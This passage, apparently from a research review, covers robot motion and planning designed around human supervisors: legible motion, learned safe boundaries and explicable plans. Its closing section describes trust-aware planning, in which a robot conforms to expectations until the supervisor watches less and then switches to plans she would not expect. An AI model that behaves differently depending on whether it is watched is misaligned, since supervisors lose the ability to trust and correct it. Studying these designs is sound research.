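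Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the two formulas. Participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned a higher score for answering correctly earlier. They averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Other participants imagined the path beforehand and rated how well the video matched it. Their ratings were 0.8 points higher for the predictable paths on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in the answers.

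### How far to exaggerate

The legibility formula doesn't stop the planner from swinging the hand much further out. The probability of red reaches 0.87 on a path through (3, 1), but that path is almost two and a half times as long as the straight one, and a supervisor who saw the robot take it would probably think the robot had malfunctioned.

C(path so far) is the same for every goal, so it cancels when Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result therefore depends only on how the two boxes compare, even if the movement is absurd, and the observer in the formula can't conclude that the arm is going to neither. The last column of this table adds that possibility. It assumes, for illustration, that any movement has a likelihood of 0.1 if the arm is going to neither box, on the scale where an efficient reach gets 1.

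| Position of the hand | Length of the whole path | Probability of red | Probability of red if "neither" is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), straight path | 2.24 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| (1, 0.6), small detour | 2.57 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| (3, 1), wide swing | 5.40 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

A small detour still helps, but the wide swing is now much worse than going straight.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) chose a simpler remedy. They kept the formula but had the planner maximize legibility only among paths whose cost C is at most a limit β. They call this set of paths a trust region because outside it the formula no longer describes how people think.

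To see where the limit should be, Dragan and Srinivasa showed each of 297 people one of seven paths of a moving dot, ranging from the predictable path to one with β = 320. Legibility rose until β = 40 and then leveled off. They had expected it to fall after that, but most people who saw the extreme path stopped the video near the beginning, so the measure missed any later confusion. So they asked another 90 people to guess the goal at the halfway point. People were more confident and more often right with β = 40 than with either the straight path or β = 320. With β = 320, they were also much more inclined to think the dot was going to neither goal.

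The value 40 applies to that dot and that arrangement of goals. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a tighter limit for human figures, because viewers seemed to lose confidence when a person moved even slightly oddly. A robot with a humanlike arm may face the same problem.

### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders alongside a real two-armed robot instead of watching one on video. The robot fetched one of four colored cups while the participant collected the ingredients for that color, so anyone who recognized the cup early could start collecting sooner.

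Each participant filled four orders with each of legible, predictable and "functional" motion. Functional motion reaches the cup without hitting anything but may twist and wander on the way. The third order was the main test, because the robot had to choose between two cups that were close together.

On that order, people identified the cup 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, there was no difference, which is consistent with the formulas.

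Most of the advantage had disappeared by the time the order was finished. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion, but the average gain in total task time was not statistically significant. In the recordings, some people guessed the cup early and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to check. A supervisor who does the same would save less attention than the 33 percent suggests.

Participants' ratings of trust and felt safety did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion, but when they had to choose, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible robot.

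Functional motion did worse than the other two on every rating. Some people saw intent in its wandering. One said the robot "tricked me", and another said it seemed to be "playing on purpose". Dragan and colleagues had made such reactions more likely by generating several random paths and picking the least legible. But planners that search at random are common in robotics, and a supervisor may not realize that an odd movement is a by-product of the search.

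Contrary to the definitions, people rated legible motion as slightly more predictable than predictable motion. In a follow-up, 16 other people watched the videos without having to guess which cup the robot was reaching for, and about 70 percent of the time they chose the predictable path as the one they had expected. People seem to decide afterward that a movement was natural if it made their job easier. Exaggerated reaches may therefore bother supervisors less than the formula for predictability implies, at least when the supervisors need to know the goal.

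The study measured coordination rather than takeovers. Participants had no reason to stop the robot because whichever cup it fetched was the right one, so measuring the effect on takeovers requires separate experiments.

### Newer ways to plan legible motion

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the supervisor's. Its method is for robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object she wants and helps her reach it, but she can't see what it has inferred. Even when the robot has inferred correctly, she keeps steering because its movement could equally lead to a different object.

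A planner can't optimize a whole path in advance if the user may change direction at any moment. Liu and colleagues therefore score each small movement a by itself:

legibility of a = log π(a | G*) − log π(a | G′)

Here π(a | G) is the probability that a person heading for G would make that movement, G* is the goal the robot has inferred, and G′ is the other goal that best fits the movement. The robot weighs this score against how close the movement brings it to G*. When the robot is confident about the goal and close to it, it takes a larger share of control, and it takes over completely if the user lets go of the joystick.

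Twenty people tried the method in a two-dimensional simulation and 15 used it on a real arm. They understood the robot's inferences better and steered less than with standard assistance. These users were in control from the beginning, so less steering doesn't mean fewer takeovers. But with standard assistance they kept steering because they could not tell that the robot had understood, and the same uncertainty can also lead supervisors to take over as a precaution.

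Other researchers use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a path through many small refinements. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) made legibility adjustable. They generated a wide variety of curved paths, ranked them by a formula for how clearly they reveal the goal, and trained the model to produce a path of any requested rank from −1 (ambiguous) to 1 (legible). At the top setting, the model matched an earlier diffusion method that could only produce highly legible motion. Shi and colleagues describe the middle setting, 0, as predictable, but a path in the middle of the ranking is not necessarily the one an observer expects.

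A robot still needs a way to decide how legible to be. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) make the robot legible only when the scene is ambiguous. Their program draws an ellipse around the route to the goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, a small network trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations steers the diffusion model. Otherwise, a network trained on the most efficient fifth steers it.

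In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, the policy behaved as intended. When the scene was ambiguous, the arm's score for keeping away from the other block rose from 0.52 to 0.70 compared with an ordinary diffusion model, while its efficiency score fell from 0.67 to 0.43. When the goal was obvious, efficiency rose from 0.65 to 0.80, while a method that always exaggerated scored only 0.31. The policy also ran on a real arm. The tea study supports the basic idea, since legible motion helped only with the ambiguous order. But neither diffusion paper tested whether people could tell the goal from the motion, and distance from the wrong block is a rough substitute for what an observer believes.

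The same reasoning works for sequences of actions. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses a standard planning program to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. After each action in a plan, the method compares the most efficient way to reach each goal with the most efficient way that includes the actions so far, much like the formula for motion. It then chooses the plan whose legibility score is highest after subtracting a penalty for length.

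The penalty was necessary. Without it, the robot could raise its score by repeating loops of actions, much as the arm swung wide. The chosen plans were about three times as long as the shortest in one version of a delivery task and about six times as long in a block-stacking task. In the block-stacking task, a small penalty reduced the length to two and a half times the shortest plan but removed most of the gain in legibility, and a larger penalty removed all of it. Persiani and Hellström did not test the plans on people.

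### Clutter and viewpoint

A helpful exaggeration can become misleading when other objects are present. Adding a green box at (3, 2) to the two-box example puts red in the middle. Halfway along the straight path, the probability of red is 0.43. After the detour to (1, 0.6), it falls to 0.36 and green becomes the most likely goal, at 0.51, because the movement that ruled out blue now points toward green. Dragan and Srinivasa found that for the middle goal in a row, the most legible path may be the predictable one.

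*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested how clutter affects people's ability to guess what a robot is reaching for. Forty participants watched real robot arms reach for one of five neatly spaced objects or one of 20 crowded together. The arm stopped twice on the way so that they could guess its target. One motion planner, an established design, kept the hand high until it was above the target. The other treated the target as attracting the hand and every other object as repelling it.

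Guesses were significantly further from the right object in the cluttered scene with both planners. The planners did equally well with five objects, but the one based on attraction and repulsion did better with 20. So good results with few objects are weak evidence that a planner will work in a cluttered scene.

Some of the decline was unavoidable, because 20 crowded objects leave more room for error than five. The experiment had no straight-line planner for comparison, so it cannot show whether legible planning still helped. Many participants asked for smoother motion or straight lines and said sharp turns confused them.

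Exaggeration also has to be visible from where the supervisor stands. If she watches the packing bench from one end, the red and blue boxes are one behind the other, and a swing to the red side is mostly movement toward or away from her. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a planner that projects the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view and calculates legibility there, which also accounts for objects that block her view.

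For robots that deliver things to people, *Legibot* (2024) excludes from the score any stretch of the path that the person can't see and adds a penalty for leaving her field of view. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several observers who each see a different part of the route. Adding a decoy goal to the same formula can also make the robot mislead some of them. A supervisor who keeps looking away is harder to plan for, since the planner has no advance information about which part of the movement she will miss.

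### When the planner misjudges the observer

All of these calculations depend on C, and the planner can only guess what an observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa discovered this when their "predictable" path for HERB matched expectations no better than the legible one. They asked five new people how they expected the robot to reach for the object and got five different answers.

One person thought the hand was so big that it would have to come from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the same motion, but thought the reason was that a robot would be more careful than a person. The third thought that HERB would move one joint at a time, the fourth that it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth that it would push against the other object for support. No single C describes all of these expectations. Five people are too few to estimate how common each one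 is, but the disagreement may explain why the effects in the larger experiment were so small.

*SLOT-V* proposes that a planner learn the observer model from data instead of relying on a hand-coded formula. Dragan and Srinivasa also suggest learning C from motions that the observer demonstrates, or letting the observer get used to the robot. In their early tests, familiarity helped with simple cost functions but much less with unnatural ones.

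People may also have different information about the robot's surroundings than the robot does. Persiani and Hellström give the example of a robot searching for people in a dangerous building while a commander follows its position on a map that doesn't show the obstacles it has found. An efficient detour around an obstacle could look to the commander like a trip to the wrong room. Their planner therefore calculates legibility on the commander's map and cost on the robot's own. In the example, it sends the robot over some of the obstacles to keep its destination clear. If the robot is wrong about what the commander's map shows, it takes a harder route without making its destination any clearer.

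### Passing a robot in a hallway

Even a correct observer model helps little if the robot communicates the wrong thing. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, September 2026) reported two experiments in a hallway 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long. A wheeled robot repeatedly met people head-on as they walked from one end to the other to put up colored stickers.

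In the first experiment, 45 people each encountered the robot under five controllers. One made the robot's destination legible, three signaled the side on which it would pass, and one had no legibility term. Goyal and colleagues calculated how long before their closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass at least 0.8 meters apart. They also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance and asked participants to rate its competence on a nine-point scale.

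| What the robot signaled | Clear pass settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding | Rated competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person's path | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

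Signaling the destination was no better than signaling nothing. In a corridor, the efficient path already makes it clear which end the robot is heading for, so the legibility formula adds no information. Participants knew the robot was going to the far end and wanted to know whether it would move out of their way. Several said the robot ignored them or took the path they were on.

People changed speed less abruptly with all three controllers that signaled a side, including the one that chose it at random, which suggests that an early signal helps even when the robot doesn't pick the side the person would prefer. But only the two controllers that adapted to the person were rated more competent than the one without legibility. Those two were also more accommodating, so their higher ratings may reflect that as much as their clear signals.

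The timing measure has a similar weakness. A robot that steps aside early creates a clear pass even if the person never notices the signal, and the controllers that created a clear pass earliest also avoided the person most. Goyal and colleagues added this measure after the fact because participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ between controllers.

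The second experiment tested whether legible motion still works on people who are paying less attention. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention in the underlying formula by dividing every cost by a number λ, which is larger for a more distracted person. With λ = 3 in the two-box example, the probability of red is 0.56 for the straight path and 0.59 for the detour. The detour is as long as before, but it raises the probability by only 3 percentage points instead of 7 or 8.

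Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered robots using the two adaptive controllers and the one without legibility. The passing side became clear 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach with the adaptive controllers, compared with 0.81 seconds without legibility. People also walked more smoothly with the controller that reinforced the emerging passing side than with the one without legibility, but their ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly.

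Distracted people may therefore benefit from legible motion without being able to report it, so a questionnaire alone could miss the effect. A busy supervisor may not benefit as much, because someone working at a packing bench has to see an exaggerated reach to gain anything from it, whereas a pedestrian benefits when the robot moves aside even if she hardly looks at it.

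## Keeping robots inside the region their supervisor believes is safe

Like the drivers of the overtaking car, a supervisor can know exactly where a robot is going and still not know whether it has detected what is in its way. Someone who supervises a team of delivery robots has this problem each time one of them heads for an obstacle. The robot will turn in time if it has detected the obstacle, but otherwise it will crash unless she steps in. She can't tell whether it has detected the obstacle until it starts to turn.

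McPherson and colleagues proposed that a robot should start turning before its supervisor begins to worry. To do that, the robot needs an estimate of her perceived safe set, the states from which she believes it can still avoid harm.

### The true safe set

The method borrows from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which situations a machine can reach or avoid. An engineer first lists the states that must never occur, such as touching an obstacle, where a vehicle's state is its position and heading. Other states are just as bad because a crash has become unavoidable. The true safe set contains every state from which the robot can still avoid the states on the engineer's list.

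To find the states from which the robot can always avoid a collision, the engineer treats the future as a game. The robot steers away from the obstacle as well as it can, while a disturbance such as wind pushes it toward the obstacle as hard as possible. The value V of a state is the smallest gap between robot and obstacle during the rest of the game. The robot can always avoid a collision if V is zero or more, but might not be able to if V is negative.

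The simulated vehicles in McPherson and colleagues' experiment had a constant speed of 3 and a maximum turning rate of 1, so the tightest circle they could drive had a radius of 3. There was no disturbance. Suppose, for illustration, that an obstacle has a radius of 1 and a vehicle is heading straight for its center from a distance d. If the vehicle turns as sharply as it can, with turning radius R, the smallest gap is

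V = √(d² + R²) − R − 1

With R = 3, V reaches zero at a distance of 2.65. A standard safety controller lets the vehicle follow any route until it reaches that distance, then makes it turn as hard as possible.

This is efficient and, in theory, safe. But until the last possible moment, a vehicle that has detected the obstacle keeps driving toward it, just as one that hasn't detected it would.

### The supervisor's boundary

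McPherson and colleagues assume that the supervisor makes a rough version of the same calculation in her head, drawing on cognitive science research suggesting that people predict physical events by running a noisy mental simulation. Her simulation may misrepresent what the robot can do. If she thinks the vehicle's tightest circle has a radius of 4, the formula gives her a value of zero at a distance of 3. Between 3 and 2.65, she believes that the vehicle can no longer stay safe, although it can.

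She may also want some room to spare, so the model gives her a margin μ and has her step in when her value falls to μ instead of zero. She won't do this at exactly the same point every time, so the model adds a random error w, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. She takes over when

V_S = μ + w

where V_S is the value according to her own idea of how the robot moves. McPherson and colleagues call this the noisy idealized supervisor. Unlike MILE, it does not compare her next action with the robot's, and asks only whether the robot has crossed a line.

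*Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020) explains why an exponential rule like MILE's, which favors options with higher values, would not work here. The value is highest far from the obstacle, so the rule would predict that the supervisor is most likely to step in when there is least reason to. A normal distribution instead puts most takeovers near the boundary.

The model also assumes that the supervisor never overestimates the robot, so she always steps in while it could still have saved itself. The robot is going to adopt her boundary, so if she thought it more agile than it is, it would learn to turn too late.

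### Estimating the boundary from past takeovers

The robot starts with a list of states in which the supervisor took over and a library of possible beliefs about how it moves. For each belief, it calculates the value of every state on the list. The mean of those values is the best estimate of μ, and their variance is the best estimate of σ².

It then picks the belief under which the recorded takeovers are most likely. With the estimates of μ and σ² in the likelihood formula, beliefs differ only in the variance, and a smaller variance gives a higher likelihood. The best-fitting belief is therefore the one under which the values at her takeovers vary least.

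Suppose that she has taken over twice. The first vehicle was heading straight for the obstacle's center from a distance of 3. The second was on course to pass 0.5 to one side of the center, and had 2.18 left to travel before drawing level with it. (For the second vehicle, (R + 0.5)² replaces R² in the formula.)

| Turning radius she might believe in | Value at first takeover | Value at second takeover | Mean | Standard deviation |
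|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the true one) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.22 | 0.07 |

A radius of 4 fits perfectly, so she seems to leave no margin and to think the vehicle turns more widely than it does. The first takeover alone could not have shown this, because someone with an accurate idea of the vehicle and a margin of 0.24 would have stepped in at the same distance. Separating a wrong belief about the robot from ordinary caution requires data from different kinds of approach.

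The radius of 4 is realistic. For one participant in the experiment, the best fit was a maximum turning rate of 0.75, which gives that radius at a speed of 3.

The robot then uses her boundary instead of the true one. It follows its planned route until her value falls to μ, then turns away from the obstacle. In the example, it turns at a distance of 3 rather than 2.65.

### When a robot crosses the boundary

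If every robot turns away from detected obstacles when it reaches the supervisor's boundary, only a robot that has missed an obstacle will cross that boundary. The supervisor is therefore right to take over when a robot crosses. McPherson and colleagues prove that a supervisor who makes no random errors, and whose boundary the robots know exactly, would make no unnecessary takeovers.

The robots in the experiment missed an obstacle 20 percent of the time. With the standard controller, robots are still driving straight when they reach the edge of the region the supervisor believes is safe, whether or not they have detected the obstacle, so the chance that a given robot has missed it is still 20 percent.

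Stepping in at that point loses more points on average than leaving the robot alone. In *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (McPherson, 2022), participants lost as many points for a crash as they earned for a delivery, and half as many for stepping in. Leaving the robot alone would lose them the equivalent of 0.2 deliveries on average, compared with 0.5 for a takeover. But the supervisor reasons soundly from a mistaken belief about the robot, which is that it would have turned by now if it had detected the obstacle.

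When the robots turn at the supervisor's boundary, she is right to conclude that a robot crossing it has failed to detect the obstacle. The chance of that rises from 20 to 100 percent as the robot crosses, and stepping in then loses half a delivery instead of a whole one. Nobody has to teach her how sharply the robots can turn, because they have changed their behavior to fit her beliefs.

Real supervisors are less consistent. About half the time, random error makes them step in before the robot reaches their average boundary, so a robot that turns exactly at that boundary turns too late to prevent those takeovers. McPherson and colleagues suggest turning earlier, at μ + 2σ, which would cover more than 97 percent of the states in which the supervisor had taken over. The robot would then take a longer detour around every detected obstacle.

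### Three teams of simulated vehicles

The experiment had three phases. Participants first drove a simulated vehicle for a minute to learn how it moved. They then watched vehicles drive toward obstacles and chose when to intervene to prevent a crash. McPherson and colleagues used these choices to estimate each person's boundary.

In the last phase, participants supervised teams of vehicles traveling back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles. They could not steer the vehicles, but they could remove an obstacle by clicking it, which counted as a takeover. A new obstacle then appeared elsewhere, so participants could not clear the whole screen. A takeover was unnecessary if all the vehicles nearby had detected the obstacle.

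The teams differed in when they turned away from detected obstacles. The standard team turned at the true boundary, and the learned team turned at the participant's estimated average boundary, μ. The conservative team used the true turning radius but treated every obstacle as twice its real size. Each participant supervised all three kinds of team, in pairs and in a balanced order, and filled in a questionnaire after each pair.

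| Team | Earlier takeovers made before the team would have turned | Predicted unnecessary takeovers, relative to standard | Unnecessary takeovers per trial | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55% | 7.31 | 58% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37% |

The choice of team significantly affected unnecessary takeovers (F(2,20) = 8.72, p < 0.01). Supervisors made significantly fewer with the learned team (p = 0.0328) and the conservative team (p < 0.01) than with the standard team. The learned and conservative teams did not differ significantly.

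The predictions come from the second phase. If someone had stepped in at a point where a team would still be driving straight on, the model predicts that she will step in again. The learned team's figure of 220 is half of 440 because the model assumes that half of all takeovers fall on each side of the average boundary. The conservative team was a harder test of the model, and people took over from it somewhat more often than predicted.

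The earlier takeovers also show that one of the model's assumptions is not quite right. In 43 of the 440 cases, people stepped in when the vehicle could no longer avoid the obstacle by itself.

Fewer unnecessary takeovers did not clearly make people trust the vehicles more. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the learned and standard teams (F(1,9) = 1.86, p = 0.21). When participants compared the learned and conservative teams, their preferences did not differ significantly from neutral (p = 0.8).

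The sample was only twelve people, aged 18 to 29. The main test covers eleven of them and the test of trust ten. McPherson and colleagues also excluded anyone whose estimated boundary was less cautious than the true one, without saying how many people that was. This kept the learned team from turning too late, but it means the experiment doesn't show how the method would work for people who overestimate a robot's agility, who are also the most likely to miss a failure.

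A larger gap is that McPherson and colleagues counted collisions and completed trips but reported no results for either, so it is unclear whether participants still caught the vehicles that failed to detect an obstacle. In theory they should have caught more of them, because a vehicle that failed to turn would have stood out sooner. It is also unclear how much the detours slowed the teams down. If all trials lasted equally long, vehicles that took wider detours would have met fewer obstacles, and that alone would have reduced unnecessary takeovers.

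### Plain caution

The conservative team did at least as well as the learned one without needing any information about its supervisor, probably because it turned earlier. In the example with an obstacle of radius 1, the standard vehicle turns at a distance of 2.65, the learned one at 3 and the conservative one at 4.

The learned team was also at a disadvantage because it turned at the average boundary, which left no room for random error. The conservative team turned early enough to cover 74 percent of the earlier takeovers, compared with 50 percent for the learned team. Assuming a normal distribution, the learned team would also have covered about 74 percent if it had turned at μ + 0.64σ. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether it is better to fit a boundary to each person or use one for everybody. A fairer test would compare a personal boundary with a general one that produced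 equally long detours.

Designers can reduce takeovers by making robots less efficient. A vehicle that stays in the depot causes no takeovers, just as the simulated lander avoided emergency stops by never landing. McPherson and colleagues describe a trade-off between efficiency and intelligibility, meaning how easily a supervisor can avoid unnecessary takeovers. They had expected people to prefer the learned team because its detours were shorter than the conservative team's for nine of the eleven participants. They suspect that participants cared more about intelligibility than efficiency, and suggest repeating the experiment with a more extreme conservative team and a task in which efficiency matters more.

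For six of the eleven participants, the learned team also behaved much like one of the other teams. Three people's estimated boundaries produced detours similar to the standard team's, and three produced detours similar to the conservative team's. The other five people's boundaries made the vehicles turn early and gradually. A personal boundary could help these five the most, but the averages combine all eleven participants.

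Designers need data about people to set even a general boundary. Doubling the size of the obstacles happened to be enough in this experiment, but a designer could not have known that without seeing where people step in. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, collected data of this kind for a humanoid robot 1.18 meters tall. It walked toward 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance they still found comfortable. Gao and colleagues calculated that, to satisfy 80 percent of them, the robot would have to stay 0.88 meters away with its arms down and 1.47 meters away with its arms stretched out in front.

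They also calculated how much this caution would limit a robot that started with its arms out and had to reach one of 17 positions between 0.8 and 1.6 meters from the person. If it kept its arms out and respected the boundary, it could reach only three. If it could stop and lower its arms on the way, it could reach ten. A robot can therefore sometimes move the boundary instead of staying outside it, so caution limits it less. But these people judged their own comfort, not whether the robot was about to fail, and a supervisor watching from a distance may respond differently.

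### Turning before the last moment

In the dissertation, McPherson criticizes the learned team for not showing that it was safe until it reached the supervisor's boundary, just as the supervisor had to decide whether to take over. Some unnecessary takeovers remained for that reason. McPherson proposes that the robot instead make its awareness of the obstacle obvious well in advance.

The method resembles Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for legible motion, except that the observer infers whether the robot is aware of an obstacle instead of where it is going. She compares two explanations of its path. If the robot is unaware of the obstacle, it minimizes a cost J₀, which covers steering effort and its final distance from the destination. If it is aware, it minimizes J₁, which is J₀ plus a penalty p for being near the obstacle. Under the same exponential rule as in their formula, the path with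 the lowest J₁ − J₀ gives the strongest evidence of awareness.

That difference is just p. A robot that cared only about proving its awareness would get as far from the obstacle as it could and forget about its destination. McPherson's method therefore allows extra weight, α, on J₁, which gives

(1 + α)J₁ − J₀ = αJ₀ + (1 + α)p

After dividing by α, the robot's objective is its ordinary cost J₀ plus (1 + 1/α) times the penalty. The penalty is multiplied by 2 when α = 1 and by 5 when α = 0.25. Making safety evident here means being more cautious, so the trade-off with efficiency remains. The advantage is that if α starts low and rises during the trip, the robot makes most of its detour early, before the supervisor has to decide whether to take over. McPherson calculated such paths for a simulated vehicle but did not test them on people.

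Another limitation, Scobee points out, is that the robot learns about the supervisor's boundary only when she already thinks something is wrong. In the experiment, vehicles drove at obstacles until people intervened, which would be unpleasant for people getting to know a real robot. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) presents a method that learns from milder signals. The user nudges the robot in a better direction while it is still inside the region she considers safe, and an emergency stop marks the edge of that region.

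A boundary learned in one session may not stay accurate either. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) presents a model of perceived safety that can be adjusted for each person, and tests it in a simulated rescue. Participants fell into a few types, so a robot might need only a few observations to choose a suitable boundary for someone new. They also felt safer when the robot behaved predictably and consistently. But those who played the casualty felt less safe after repeated exposure to the robot. If supervisors change in the same way, a robot that kept using its first estimate would eventually turn too late to reassure them.

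## Choosing plans the supervisor expects, and being watched less

A robot's route through a building can puzzle a supervisor as much as the path of its hand can. Even if she knows where the robot is going and sees that it is avoiding every obstacle, she may stop it when it turns down a corridor for no reason she can see. Often she is puzzled only because the robot has newer information than she does.

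### Measuring how expected a plan is

An explicable plan is one close to what the supervisor would expect, given her own understanding of the task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning around people, assumes that she expects whichever plan is cheapest according to her mental model. The explicability of a plan π is then

EX(π) = −δ(π_E, π)

where π_E is the plan she expects and δ is a measure of the distance between the two plans. The score is 0 for a perfect match and negative for anything else. A common choice for δ is the extra cost of the robot's plan, as the supervisor would calculate it.

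Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a warehouse, through a north hallway or around a south loop. On the supervisor's map, the hallway takes 5 minutes and the loop takes 9. But someone stacked pallets in the hallway this morning, and the robot would need 10 minutes to move them. The loop is now the faster route. To the supervisor it looks like a waste of 4 minutes, so its explicability is −4. The hallway has an explicability of 0 but would take the robot 15 minutes.

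In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) measure distance in three ways other than extra cost. They compare the actions in the two plans, the way each action makes the next one possible, and the sequence of situations the robot passes through. They then ask people to mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, and fit a formula that predicts the share of actions marked explicable from the three distances.

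A single odd action can spoil an otherwise good plan. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. Since each added action can raise or lower the score, their planner keeps searching for better plans after it finds a promising one, up to a cost limit.

### Conforming or explaining

The warehouse robot can avoid looking wrong by taking the hallway, or by taking the loop and telling the supervisor about the pallets. Once she has corrected her map, it also shows the hallway taking 15 minutes, and the loop's explicability rises from −4 to 0. If sending the message counts as 1 minute, taking the loop and explaining totals 10 minutes, compared with 15 for the hallway.

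Researchers call this kind of explanation model reconciliation, because it brings the supervisor's model of the task closer to the robot's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) presents it as the alternative to choosing the plan the supervisor expects. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), people in experiments with maps understood such explanations and thought they were necessary.

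Explaining is harder when the radio link is poor or the supervisor is busy. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) therefore let the planner mix the two remedies. It looks for the plan and explanation that minimize

number of corrections to the supervisor's map + α × extra cost to the robot

on condition that the plan is the best one on her corrected map. A larger α makes the robot's time more important, which leads to cheaper plans and longer explanations.

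In their demonstration, a robot has to photograph a location in a damaged building, and its commander's map predates the disaster. The robot can clear rubble from a passage and make one correction to the map, or take an easier route past a collapsed wall and make three. Even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needs an explanation, because the route the commander expects is no longer possible.

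Chakraborti and colleagues also showed 27 people routes on a map that might be out of date. Participants earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best one, lost 20 for a wrong answer and paid 5 for an explanation. On average, the three kinds of plan compared as follows:

| Plan | Corrections to the map | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
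| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the participant | 0 | 16 |

If a single task had these values, the planner would choose the expected plan for α below about 0.13, the lowest-cost plan for α above 0.5, and the balanced plan in between.

Participants asked for explanations much less often when they saw the plan they expected. But they asked about as often with the balanced plan as with the robot's optimal one, because both looked wrong on their map. If supervisors react in the same way, a robot gains little by only partly meeting their expectations, unless it explains itself before they take over. Even when the route was the best one on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because finding the best route takes effort and they lost points for mistakes.

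Explaining also reveals disagreements, an advantage the formula leaves out. A supervisor who hears that pallets are blocking the hallway can reply that someone removed them an hour ago. If the robot silently does what she expects, neither her map nor the robot's gets corrected.

### Earning trust and then using it

Conforming to the supervisor's expectations on every task is inefficient. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) propose that a robot conform until the supervisor trusts it enough to watch it less, and then switch to its own, more efficient plans.

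Their model divides the supervisor's trust into levels, with a particular task for each level. Before each task, she decides whether to watch, with a probability ω(i) that falls as her trust level i rises. If she watches and sees something unexpected, she may stop the robot. She stops it earlier if she trusts it less or if the plan is further from what she expected. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot knows her trust level, for example by asking her, and can estimate when she would stop each plan.

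A higher-level decision process then chooses one of three plans for each task. The explicable plan perfectly matches the supervisor's expectations, after an explanation if necessary. The optimal plan is the most efficient for the robot and comes with no explanation. The balanced plan falls between the two in both efficiency and explicability.

The choice affects later tasks because it changes her trust. After a perfectly explicable plan, trust rises by one level. After any other plan, there are three possibilities:

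- Trust rises with probability 1 − ω(i), because she did not watch and learned only that the robot had finished the job.
- Trust stays the same with probability ω(i) × P, because she watched and the plan was close enough to what she expected.
- Trust falls with probability ω(i) × (1 − P), because she watched and the plan was too strange.

P is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more explicable plans. Trust cannot rise above the highest level, so it stays there if the supervisor does not watch.

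The expected cost of a plan at trust level i is

(1 − ω(i)) × cost of the whole plan + ω(i) × cost if she watches

If the supervisor watches and stops the robot, the cost includes the work the robot had already done and a penalty for not finishing. The decision process minimizes the total cost over all future tasks, counting later tasks somewhat less.

Suppose a supervisor watching the warehouse robot would stop it 3 minutes into the loop, and a failed delivery adds a penalty of 20 minutes. The expected total for the loop is then 9(1 − ω) + 23ω, or 9 + 14ω, minutes. The table uses the watching rates that Zahedi and colleagues estimated from their experiment.

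| Trust level | Chance that she watches | Expected cost of the loop | Cost of the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 72% | 19.1 | 15 |
| 2 | 64% | 17.9 | 15 |
| 3 | 52% | 16.3 | 15 |
| 4 (highest) | 23% | 12.3 | 15 |

On a single trip, the loop is worth the risk only when the supervisor's trust is at its highest level. Taking the hallway at lower levels also raises her trust, which makes later trips around the loop less risky.

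But telling her about the pallets would take 10 minutes at every level, which is better than either silent option. The model allows this, since a route she expects after an explanation counts as explicable. The robots in the experiment, however, could not explain anything.

### The experiment

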